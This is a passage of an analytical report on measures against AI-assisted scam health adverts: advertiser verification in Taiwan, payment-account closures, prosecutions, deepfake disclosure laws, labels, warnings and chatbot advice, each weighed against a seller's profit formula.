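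### What a ban costs a verified seller

When a platform removes an advert, the seller can use generative AI to replace the video for a few dollars. If the platform bans a seller whose identity it has checked, he has to find another person or company to advertise under, and generative AI can't register a company or open a bank account for him.

In the profit formula, the price of a new identity is part of the fixed cost F. The invented campaign, with a fixed cost of $100, makes a profit of $1,200 in ten days, so an identity that lasted for one campaign would have to cost more than $1,200 to deter the seller. If the platform removed the campaign after five days, a price above $550 would be enough. If the seller ran five full campaigns with one identity, it would have to cost more than $6,000.

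Verification therefore works better if the platform bans a seller soon after catching him. Meta was slow to do so, according to the Reuters articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. In 2024 a small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500. If each of eight flags ended one ten-day campaign, the hypothetical seller would have made $9,600 before his ban.

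New accounts are a sensible place to start checking. According to a 2022 Meta analysis, 70% of new advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or shoddy products, though a Meta spokesman says the company disables many such accounts quickly. In Taiwan, Meta found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that means twice the total, advertisers who had submitted their details still produced a third of the problematic adverts.

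### Taiwan's law

The main test of verification is in Taiwan. In 2023, after a sharp rise in adverts for investment scams, it ordered platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Meta got the extra time it asked for, but did not satisfy the regulators. A broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, came into force on 31 July 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. That September the government named Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok as the operators the law covers. Since 1 January 2025 they have had to check who places and pays for each advert, and disclose this to users, as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains.

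Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $6,900 to $345,000), and the digital ministry has counted each advert as a separate offence. The operators must also remove a suspected scam advert within 24 hours of an official notice. An operator that misses the deadline may have to compensate the victims jointly with the advertiser.

The fines so far have been small. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $33,000) in May 2025 for two adverts that did not disclose who was behind them, NT$15 million weeks later for 23 more cases, and NT$2.5 million in August for failing to remove false adverts in time. The ministry put the total for 2025 at about $590,000.

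Before the new rules, Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or the sale of banned products. The fines equal about 15 hours of that revenue.

The threat of larger fines had more effect. Meta's staff expected to pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advert, and calculated that the total would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

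### How far did scam adverts fall?

Meta and the Taiwanese government give very different answers, and other official counts differ again:

| Who counted | What they counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Scam adverts in Taiwan and Singapore, immediately after verification | Down by up to 29% |
| Digital ministry | Investment scam adverts, over about a year to late 2025 | Down 96% |
| Digital ministry | Adverts that impersonate someone, same period | Down 94% |
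| Anti-fraud centre | Investment fraud cases, December 2024 to March 2025 | Down 52% |
| Anti-fraud centre | Other fraud cases, same period | Down 20% |
| Financial regulator | Scam reports involving Meta and Google, January to May 2025, against a year earlier | Up 7% |
| Police | Losses to telecom and online fraud, July 2026 against August 2024 | Down 71% |

Meta tested what happened to scam adverts when verification began. The ministry measured two types of scam over a longer period, in which much else changed. Taiwan had set up a portal where citizens could report fraudulent adverts, the Ministry of Digital Affairs had commissioned software to detect them on social media, and platforms had 24 hours to remove them. Financial advertisers had also faced identity checks since the 2023 law. The 96% is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of all these measures.

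Meta's figure is closer to the effect of verification alone, but Meta reported it as "up to" 29%, so it is the best result Meta found. It also covers only the immediate effect, which could shrink as banned sellers find new identities or grow as Meta bans more of them.

There are reasons to doubt that scam adverts fell by 96%. The regulator's count of scam reports rose slightly in the first five months of verification, according to the Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2025), though reports also rise when people look harder. Investment fraud cases fell from 186 a day to 90, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025). That is a fall of about 52% (the headline's 48% is the share that remained). Other fraud fell by 20% at the same time, so part of the drop may have had a cause that affected all kinds of scam.

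The removal counts don't suggest that scammers gave up, either. Meta removed 10.9 million scam adverts in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (King of Computer Media, 2026) reports that about 3.1 million of those removals came in 2026. That is about 480,000 a month, up from about 355,000 a month before. Better detection could explain the rise, and a removed advert may have had few viewers, but large numbers of scam adverts were still getting into the system 18 months after verification began.

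A regulator's count of scam adverts can also mislead. When Meta feared that Japan would make verification compulsory, its staff worked out which words Japanese officials typed into the public Ad Library, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. The searches soon returned almost nothing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta's spokesman said that deleting the adverts from the library also removed them from the platform. Reuters does not report that Meta did this in Taiwan, but the Japanese case is a reason to prefer police records of losses to counts from the library.

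### What happened to fake doctors in Taiwan?

Neither the 29% nor the 96% is specific to health adverts. The ministry's figure for impersonation may include fake doctors, but the ministry gives no separate total for them. In June 2024, before verification became universal, Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【詐騙】臉書廣告「大林慈濟醫院呂紹睿醫師推薦藥品」?* (2024) reported that more than 100 scam adverts on Facebook had misused one orthopaedic surgeon's name that year. Nobody has published a later count for the same surgeon.

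Chen found that deepfakes of several leading doctors were still being used to sell remedies in 2026. The superintendent of Taipei Veterans General Hospital, an orthopaedic surgeon, has seen deepfakes of himself recommending pain creams, nasal sprays and supplements for kidney disorders. The hospital now trains its telephone staff to tell callers that its doctors don't sell medicine online. But Taiwan's identity check applies only to adverts, and Chen does not separate paid adverts from free posts.

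Some sellers may have moved to free posts. The 2024 adverts linked to one-page shops, which are websites built to sell a single product. Police figures published in August 2026 show that losses to scams involving online posts and one-page shops had risen by 733%, and cases by 56%. King of Computer Media attributes the rise to fraudsters moving to posts once the platforms had largely blocked their adverts.

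Fake cures are probably not the main cause of the increase. The average loss per case must have grown more than fivefold, which is hard to explain with $60 bottles of capsules, and the recent examples involve cheap farm produce and fan merchandise on Threads, Meta's text-based network. Still, most sales of fake cures would appear in this category, which rose sharply while fraud as a whole fell.

### Where the blocked adverts went

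A Meta advertiser can choose several countries for one campaign. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser's adverts in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, and one document warned that the harm would move too. Staff concluded that unless Meta verified advertisers everywhere, it would move scams to other countries rather than reduce them.

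Horwitz saw the same gap when he placed his test adverts. He could not choose Taiwan or Singapore in Meta's system, but he could choose the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

A fall in scam adverts in one country therefore overstates the worldwide benefit. If 29 of every 100 scam adverts disappeared from Taiwan and 20 of them ran elsewhere, the world would have 9 fewer. Reuters does not report how many moved. The seller's profit formula would not change if viewers in the other countries were as cheap to reach and as likely to buy.

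Some health adverts should be harder to move to another country. A video of Da-Wen Lu recommending eye drops is of little use in Brazil, where he is little known. AI weakens this protection, because a seller can replace Lu with an invented Brazilian specialist and translate the script for a few cents. A capsule seller that already advertises in ten languages could lose Taiwan with little effect on its business.

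Fraudsters can also switch platforms. Check My Ads, an American campaign group, blames this on the lack of a common standard and backs a model bill that individual states could adopt (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). But a rule in one state could push adverts into other states, much as Taiwan's rule pushed them abroad.

Diverting adverts to other countries may eventually encourage more of them to act. In briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's staff warned that countries receiving these adverts would probably crack down too. Meta has since added Thailand to the places where it requires verification. In Singapore, police said in 2024 that more than 90% of social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. The country plans to broaden its checks.

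### Meta's objections

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could cost it up to 4.8% of its total revenue. That would be up to $7.9 billion of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. One outside company quoted at least $20 per advertiser, but Meta says it turned the company down because the company's process was too slow. Staff thought Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, so time was not the main obstacle.

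The revenue estimate explains much of Meta's reluctance. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, according to an internal document. Meta's spokesman said this was not a hard limit. Verifying every advertiser could have cost 32 times that share. Some of the lost revenue would come from fraudsters, and some from honest small businesses that failed the check or didn't bother with it.

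Meta has publicly objected that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more powerful tools. Google's experience partly supports this. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. That year it still blocked or removed 8.3 billion adverts and suspended 24.9 million accounts worldwide.

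Meta's staff wrote in 2024 that identity checks were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". In April 2025, an internal review of fraudsters' online communities concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Reset Tech's counts can't settle the matter because Google's archive is much harder to search.

Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 and 70% by late 2025, and in March 2026 Meta set a target of 90% by the end of the year, according to PPC Land (2026). The remaining 10% would come from businesses that Meta considers low-risk. On 2024 revenue, that is about $16 billion, enough to pay for three million campaigns the size of the invented one, so the effect on fraud depends heavily on how well Meta judges risk.

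It is unclear whether Meta will meet the target. On 19 November 2026 its policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan said that 50% of advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). That half could easily account for more than 70% of Meta's revenue, because large companies spend far more than small ones.

Two weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) named advertiser verification as one way for Meta to fix its handling of scam adverts. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, that would be $9.9 billion, about what Meta estimated universal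 verification would cost it in the first year.

### Forged papers and rented accounts

A fraudster can avoid a ban on his own name by using someone else's. AI makes part of this cheaper because it can forge the documents, as Propellerfish found in China. How much this helps him depends on what the platform checks. A picture of an identity card is only as reliable as the software that examines it, whereas a bank or telephone company has its own record of the customer. Taiwan's rules allow operators to compare an advertiser's details with a bank account, and they require stronger checks for riskier advertisers.

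Fraudsters can also get around the check by renting an account, because the platform then verifies the account's owner and not the person using it. Horwitz paid $30 or less for an account, which is small next to the $1,200 that the invented campaign earns. Taiwan makes this harder by requiring platforms to identify whoever pays for an advert as well as whoever places it, so a fraudster who rents a name now also needs a source of money that matches it.

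Other sellers are willing to use a real company. Beijing Tengze had a registration and a named majority owner, so it might have passed an identity check unless someone had also visited the address. Medvi and Wellness Nest are not anonymous either. For such firms, verification helps mainly by giving regulators someone to pursue.

Verification also doesn't limit what advertisers can say. In 2024 Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the platform's rules. A Meta presentation described the rest as violating "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A verified seller whose claims stay within the rules can keep advertising under his own name.

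### The 2024 crackdown on Chinese adverts

Meta's campaign against banned adverts from China shows what the company can do without a law. In late 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned adverts from 19% to 9%, but by mid-2025, after the team had gone, the share was back up to about 16%. Meta also froze access for new Chinese agencies, lifted the freeze, then reimposed it after half of the new agencies' advertising turned out to break its rules. Meta had verified those agencies, but not necessarily the clients whose adverts they placed.

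Reuters does not list the team's tools, so we can't tell whether identity checks caused the fall. The team may have shortened L by removing adverts sooner. Meta normally left suspect adverts from its large Chinese agencies running until a person reviewed them. This could take days, which was long enough for scammers to get "massive impressions", according to one document.

Closing accounts may achieve little because advertisers can switch to others. In May 2025 Meta's staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of banned adverts in a month, an average of $35,000 each. They proposed closing only the accounts responsible for $2.8 million of that, and expected the advertisers to move their adverts to accounts that were still open. A $30 fee for a new account will do little to deter an advertiser who spends $35,000 a month. Meta says that the figures were not final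 and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

The comparison with Taiwan favours a legal requirement, because Meta could end its own crackdown whenever it chose.

### Charging suspected fraudsters more

Meta bans an advertiser automatically only when its systems estimate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. Since 2024 it has charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more in its advertising auctions. Unlike a ban, this lets an honest business that Meta wrongly suspects keep advertising, though at a higher price. If Meta banned everyone it thought 60% likely to be a fraudster, about four in ten of those it banned would be honest.

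In the profit formula, the penalty raises a, the advertising cost per view, which AI does not lower. A 26% surcharge would stop the invented seller, who pays 1 cent per view. But a seller who reaches people with painful joints, as in the earlier example, earns 2.94 cents per view, so Meta would have to almost triple its price to stop him. The penalty therefore drives out the least persuasive sellers first and leaves those who are best at finding people in pain.

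Meta says scam reports fell after the surcharge, but it has not published the size of the surcharge or of the fall. It keeps the extra money from suspects who continue to advertise. When it discovered how many of Beijing Tengze's adverts broke its rules, it charged the company more and kept selling it adverts. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

### Licences and certificates

Verifying an advertiser's identity doesn't show whether he is allowed to sell the product. Since 2022, Google has also required advertisers of financial services in Taiwan to be licensed organisations, according to 劉 (2024), and LINE has a similar rule for investment products. In the second quarter of 2024, Taiwan's police asked Meta to remove 46,517 investment scam adverts and Google only 1,466, according to the police notice *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告* (內政部警政署, 2024).

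The two companies differ in too many ways for that to be a fair test. Google had been verifying advertisers for years, and fraudsters may have preferred Facebook. But the 32 to 1 difference was in the type of advert that Google had restricted most tightly, which is what we would expect if the licence rule worked.

The equivalent in health is certification. In the United States and some other countries, large platforms require online pharmacies to be certified by an outside body before advertising prescription medicines. A programme such as GlavMed, which sold medicines without prescription, should find it hard to get certified. Certification could also matter for companies that sell compounded weight-loss drugs.

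A rule for pharmacies does much less about fake cures, because most of their sellers don't claim to run a pharmacy. All 390 products in Reset Tech's collection were on sale as supplements, so such a rule would probably have stopped few of them. Strict rules for medicines might give sellers another reason to call their products supplements.

In Taiwan, when the law requires official approval for an advert, as it does for drugs and medical devices, the platform must display the permit number. Moderators could check this number without judging any medical claim. To cover fake cures, the rule would have to extend to any supplement whose advert mentions a disease.

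## Do payment blocks, prosecutions, labels and warnings work?

A seller who passes a platform's identity check, or never faces one because they post for free, still has to collect the buyer's money. Banks and card networks can interfere with the payment without knowing who made the advert.

### Three banks

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced spam from the email to the delivery of the goods. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam for medicines, herbal products, replica watches and pirated software. They worked out which affiliate programme ran each shop and placed more than 100 orders. For 76 of the orders, they identified the bank that took the payment for the shop.

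The study found only 13 banks handling the shops' payments, and three of them served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam. One of the three, in St Kitts, processed payments for most of the herbal orders because a single programme, ZedCash, ran most of the herbal brands. The 95% is a share of emails sent, so the share of sales could be different.

Other parts of the business were also concentrated, but sellers could replace them cheaply. One Russian registrar had issued almost 40% of the web addresses, yet a new address cost under $1 in bulk. By contrast, a new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took at least five days to get, and the provider held back part of the shop's takings as security. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months and saw only one new bank.

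The researchers proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served these shops. Small test purchases would update the list of those banks faster than sellers could find new ones. But the researchers saw a legal basis for this only with prescription drugs, replicas and pirated software, and called herbal products "a more complex issue". Most fake cures are sold as supplements, so blocking payments for them would be harder to justify legally.

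### What happened when accounts closed

Companies whose brands were being copied soon tried something similar. They bought a product from a suspect shop and reported the sale to the card network, which identified the shop's bank and told it to act or face fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of counterfeit software for about two years, placing 429 successful orders. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints, and in nearly every case the shop's account disappeared within 30 days.

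The programmes often survived. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers ordered from a programme whose account had gone, with percentages worked out from the paper's counts:

| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
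| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly caused sellers to lose their banks. They seem to have ended sales only for software, and that result is based on six of 16 accounts. Some orders may also have failed because a shop had spotted the researchers.

The software campaign probably did better because one manufacturer targeted every programme and every new account. The pharmacies were richer and more numerous, and the complaints against them were less complete. In November 2011 a software programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and asked them to stop sending customers. A forum member soon reported that all the software programmes had closed.

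Changing banks still costs money. Payment providers that accept risky businesses commonly hold back 10% of sales for 90 to 180 days, and a programme that loses its account is likely to lose that money, which could exceed $1 million. The invented campaign with a $100 fixed cost has sales of $9,000 and a profit of $1,200. If the bank keeps the $900 it has held back, the profit falls to $300. Fees on high-risk accounts are also 10% or more per sale, where an ordinary shop might pay under 2%. An extra eight percentage points would cost another $720, turning the $300 profit into a $420 loss.

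The main advantage of payment blocks over removals and warning letters is that they can reach money the seller has already earned. A bank that closes his account on day 30 can still keep a tenth of the revenue from his past sales, and generative AI does nothing to reduce that loss.

The sellers' defences hurt them too. Some pharmacies began to demand a photo of the customer's identity card to keep out investigators, and one affiliate said only about 10% of his orders were going through. Another wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

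Others found ways round the complaints. Two software sellers stopped offering the complaining company's products and kept their accounts. Pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent. Programmes also disguised their business. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the right business category, but in the study's last eight months about half carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries.

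The method is poorly suited to fake cures, because only the owner of a copied brand could make this kind of complaint, and someone who sells turmeric capsules under his own label hasn't copied a brand. ZedCash, the main herbal seller, moved to two Chinese banks and was still using them when the study ended. But anyone can report an account that hides the nature of its business, and many banks close such accounts quickly. A regulator or consumer group could therefore make test purchases of supplements and report those whose payments are labelled as groceries.

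### Do sellers still depend on a few accounts?

Those studies are more than a decade old, and sellers now build shops with mainstream software and take payment through apps. *SCAMMAGNIFIER* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a bottleneck remains. Its software flagged 46,746 fraudulent shops between May 2023 and June 2024 and went through the checkout far enough to read the merchant ID, the number that tells a payment company whom to pay. One large financial company matched the IDs against its records and linked them to 14,394 web addresses.

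Ten merchant IDs accounted for 54.55% of those sites. Nearly 59% of the fraudulent shops used Shopify, 19% Wix and 19% Squarespace, so these three companies could in principle close almost all of them. Bitaab and colleagues tried several times to report shops to Shopify but never reached the right department.

This is good evidence of concentration, but the sites mostly sold things like clothes and purses, and the team did not test what happens after an account closes. It also could not see payments on sites that processed cards themselves. Sellers on 263 sites were already hiding from payment companies by sending buyers through a second web address just before payment, so the companies saw a different shop.

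A newer count suggests that sellers have spread their sites across more merchant accounts. Recorded Future's *Purchase Scams* (2026) reports 1,800 merchant accounts across 2,500 scam websites in the first half of 2026. If each account served a similar number of sites, closing ten accounts would affect about 14 sites. Recorded Future, which sells fraud intelligence, studied card payments, so the two counts may cover different sellers.

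PayPal restricts accounts used for some kinds of fraud far more often than others. *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024) reports that when researchers gave PayPal the addresses fake technical support scammers had used, it had already restricted 97% of the accounts. *Pirates of Charity* (2024) reports that PayPal recognised 1,513 accounts used by fake charities. It had restricted 26% of them at some point, but only about 11% were under restriction when the researchers shared their data. The rate for supplement sellers who ship a real bottle is probably closer to that for fake charities, since many of their customers never complain.

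Cryptocurrency payments bypass banks, so buyers can't file chargebacks. Taking cryptocurrency therefore lowers r, the cost of refunds and payment fees in the profit formula, but it probably lowers the conversion rate q by much more, because few people with sore knees will open a cryptocurrency account to buy a $60 bottle. Some of the software sellers in *Priceless* tried PayPal and Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, and McCoy and colleagues heard only of failures. Bitcoin is far more familiar now, so that finding may be out of date.

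The most direct evidence about supplements comes from a criminal case. Phillip Gannuscia of Salt Lake City sold dietary products through misleading adverts, and banks often closed his card accounts because so many customers demanded their money back. From about December 2018 to April 2022, he replaced them with accounts in the names of fake companies, set up with the personal details of family and friends, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Defendant Sentenced in $100M Dietary Supplement Fraud and Money Laundering Scheme* (2026). The closures forced him to keep opening accounts, but he still gained more than $1.5 million.

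### How long prosecutions take

A federal judge sentenced Gannuscia to 36 months in prison and ordered him to give up a Porsche. He had laundered card payments while under a permanent court order not to.

The best-known case against a COVID-19 cure ended with longer prison sentences. The Genesis II Church had marketed its bleach solution for cancer, HIV and diabetes long before the pandemic, and it answered its April 2020 warning letter by promising to keep selling. It called the price a donation, but buyers had to pay fixed amounts. Mark Grenon and three family members took in more than $1 million. They kept selling after a court ordered them to stop, and they threatened the judge. A jury convicted all four in July 2023. Two received 151 months, partly for contempt of court, and the other two received 60 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leaders of "Genesis II Church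 of Health and Healing"* (2023).

| Seller | Product | Began | Sentenced | Years between | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Daniel Smith | Bleach solution | 2007 | 2015 | 8 | 51 months |
| The Grenons | Bleach solution | about 2010 | 2023 | 13 | 60 to 151 months |
| Phillip Gannuscia | Supplements | 2018 | 2026 | 7 | 36 months |
| Michel Poirier | Weight-loss products | 2011 | 2026 | 15 | 36 months |

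The Grenons' starting date is the founding of the church. Poirier, a Canadian, advertised with invented doctors and customers a decade before generative AI could produce them. He also cut production costs by using worthless cheques to pay the American companies that printed and posted his brochures. His scheme ended in 2016, and the IRS's *Canadian citizen sentenced to 3 years for defrauding U.S. victims* (2026) puts the losses at more than $1.2 million.

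Prison stops the people in it, but whether it discourages others is much less clear. Years before the pandemic, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a 51-month sentence for Smith, who sold the same bleach product as the Grenons, yet the Grenons carried on. Other sellers may have quit without anyone noticing, so this case is only weak evidence that prison fails to deter.

A delay of seven to 15 years is too long to stop a campaign that lasts ten days. Each of the three later cases also involved more than $1 million. A newcomer who earns a few thousand dollars using an invented doctor is unlikely to attract a federal investigation, let alone an extradition. If cheap AI mostly adds small sellers, as seems likely for free posts, prosecution will miss most of the growth.

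### Rules about faked people

New laws regulate the fake itself rather than the claim about the product. The EU's AI Act requires people who make deepfakes with AI in their professional work to disclose that the content is fake. It also requires the makers of generators to mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Under the Act, both duties start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

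American state laws cover different parts of the problem. Tennessee's 2024 law protects only real people's voices and likenesses. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-made people who do not resemble anyone identifiable. That covers invented experts but not deepfakes of real doctors. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Even if the seller were certain to be caught, a first fine would leave the hypothetical campaign with $200 of its $1,200 profit.

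All these duties depend on the seller's honesty, and a seller who lies about curing diabetes has no reason to be honest about his video. The marks that generators add are more promising because they don't require his cooperation, but they help only if he uses a generator that adds them and platforms look for them.

Doctors whose likenesses are used in adverts without their consent have had little help. Pelley (2026) found that there was still no clear method for getting such videos taken down (*Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*, a report for the Canadian broadcaster CBC). Karan Rajan, a doctor whose 2023 podcast interview about endometriosis became a supplement advert, said he had asked the company to stop using his likeness (EBU Spotlight's *'Deepfake epidemic'*), but doctors can do this only when there is a company they can contact.

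Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reports a warning that patients could sue impersonated doctors over advice they never gave or counterfeit products they never endorsed. The American Medical Association wants guidance on how targeted doctors should respond, and on whether malpractice and cyber insurance can help. These steps would protect doctors after the event but would not change any part of the seller's profit calculation.

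### Would a label put buyers off?

A label could lower q if viewers saw it and cared. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States news headlines with and without labels. People trusted a headline less when it was labeled "AI-generated", whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling the headline false. So viewers do react to an AI label, but they still need to know whether the content is true, and they can't learn that from the label.

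Even a clear warning may not stop a deepfake of a doctor from influencing viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that it was a deepfake. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The experiments did not test medical claims, but a viewer might well remember that a specialist recommended a remedy and forget that the video was fake.

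Partial labelling can also mislead people. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people believed the false headlines without warnings a little more. If honest advertisers label their AI-made actors and sellers of fake cures don't, the missing labels could make the fraudulent ads more believable.

TikTok told Full Fact that it requires users to label AI-generated content, but it left up the altered videos of David Taylor-Robinson until Full Fact got in touch. TikTok blamed a moderation error. Under the most popular video, a viewer had written that the products sounded worth trying but expensive.

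### Warnings and lessons

A warning would make the hypothetical campaign with a $100 fixed cost fail if it stopped about a fifth of the buyers. The version that reaches more people with painful joints could lose almost two-thirds of its buyers and still cover its costs, and a seller who gets 50,000 free views could lose 12 of his 15.

Warnings can have a useful effect, at least against other kinds of fraud. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Scheibe and colleagues telephoned people who had already lost money to telemarketers and warned them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer called with a mock offer. People who had been warned were less likely to accept, even if the warning had described a different scam. Those warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, but that advantage had weakened by the fourth week.

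This evidence is unusually realistic because the people did not know the second call was a test. It also suggests that a warning about the general pitch for fake cures (a famous doctor, a secret the pharmacies hide, a cure in days) might last longer than a warning about a particular product, which would be outdated once the product's name changed.

The effects of lessons about fraud seem to last longer with repetition. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, found that short online lessons made people less interested in fraudulent investments, and that the effect lasted at least six months with a reminder. Participants judged hypothetical offers and risked no money of their own.

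Neither experiment involved remedies, and someone in pain may respond differently from someone offered a prize or a high return. Warnings are also hard to target. A seller pays a platform to find the people most likely to buy, while a public health agency usually sends the same leaflet to everyone. An agency could buy adverts aimed at people who click on arthritis cures, but it would have to outbid the seller, and Medicare scammers were paying about 5.8 cents a view to reach older Americans.

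A warning at the checkout avoids that problem. Bitaab and colleagues built a browser extension that compares a shop's merchant ID with those of known fraudulent shops. Among 497 sites that users checked, it flagged 66 of the 86 that experts judged fraudulent, up from 51 without the merchant IDs, and wrongly flagged two of the 411 honest ones. They did not measure whether users who saw the warning stopped buying. People who install such a tool are also likely to be careful shoppers already.

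### Asking a chatbot

Many people can now ask a language model for advice before they buy. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked seven language models and 1,201 people to advise investors. The 12 offers ranged from an index fund to schemes promising impossible returns. Half of the investors asked for an honest assessment, and the other half already sounded enthusiastic. The investors then pushed back against the advice.

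The models never endorsed a fraudulent offer at the start, across 3,360 conversations. The people endorsed one about 13–14% of the time, and more than three-quarters of them had rated highly for financial literacy. An enthusiastic investor didn't soften the models' warnings. After the investor pushed back, 16–26% of the people withdrew their warnings, against 0–8% of the models. This second gap is less certain because it relies on people's reports of their own advice. When a model judged their written answers instead, far fewer had backed down.

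Part of the models' advantage came from being more cautious about investments in general. They endorsed the sound ones only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

GPT-4o mini's warnings dropped by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 once the investor pushed back, while Claude's grew slightly stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the blatant frauds but gave much weaker warnings than the other models about doubtful offers. All of these models are at least a year old.

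Asking a chatbot about a remedy is probably better than asking the seller. But the frauds in Powdthavee's study could be recognised by their impossible figures, such as a return of 40% a year with no risk. A claim that moringa lowers blood sugar contains no such figure, and a model may find small or poor studies that seem to support it. Fake cures are more like the study's doubtful offers, where the models did worst.

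Patients may also struggle to judge a chatbot's answer. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted inaccurate medical advice from a model about as much as a doctor's. If a chatbot wrongly recommends a supplement, the buyer will have little protection and the seller will get free promotion.

The advice helps only people who ask. In the $100 campaign, about one buyer in five would have to ask, get a warning and follow it before the seller lost money. That could happen, given how many people use chatbots, but those who check are probably not the ones most eager to buy.

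Some people will soon have an AI model do their buying as well. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested AI agents on imitation scam websites, ten of which offered prescription medicines without a prescription or a valid licence. The best of six models fell for none of the ten, and the worst fell for six. Ten sites is a small sample, and they resemble GlavMed more than a supplement shop. Still, the gap suggests that the choice of model would matter a great deal to customers who delegate their shopping.

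### The measures compared

In the table, L is the number of days a campaign stays up, F is the fixed cost, a is the advertising cost per view, r is refunds and payment fees, and q is the share of viewers who buy.

| Measure | Term changed | Best evidence | Tested on health fraud? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing adverts and posts | L | Moderate: antivaccine posts fell on Facebook, but engagement did not clearly fall | No, on vaccine misinformation | Sellers can replace a cheap advert at once |
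| Warning letters | L | Weak: the FDA marks 69% of its COVID-19 letters as corrected | Yes | The seller keeps the product and past profits |
| Advertiser verification | F | Moderate: Meta saw scam adverts fall by up to 29% | Not separately | Rented identities, and adverts that move abroad |
| Higher prices for suspects | a | Weak: Meta has not published its tests | No | Sellers who find the keenest buyers can pay |
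| Refusals by AI models | F | Moderate: some models refuse consistently | Yes, but only for text | A seller needs one model that complies |
| Closing payment accounts | r and F, and L for every advert at once | Moderate: software sellers closed, while most pharmacies changed banks | On illegal pharmacies, and in one supplement case | Shell companies, and no brand owner to complain |
| Prosecution | L, plus a penalty that the formula omits | Strong that it stops the person in prison, weak on deterring others | Yes | Takes seven to 15 years and misses small sellers |
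| Disclosure laws | F, through fines, and q | None yet | No | Dishonest sellers won't disclose |
| AI labels | q | Moderate: a small loss of trust in news headlines | No | Unlabelled fakes may gain trust |
| Warnings and lessons | q | Moderate: fewer people accept a mock scam weeks later | No | The effect can fade, and the warning has to arrive before the advert |
| Advice from a chatbot | q | Moderate: no model endorsed a fraudulent investment at first | No | The buyer has to ask, and remedies are harder to judge |
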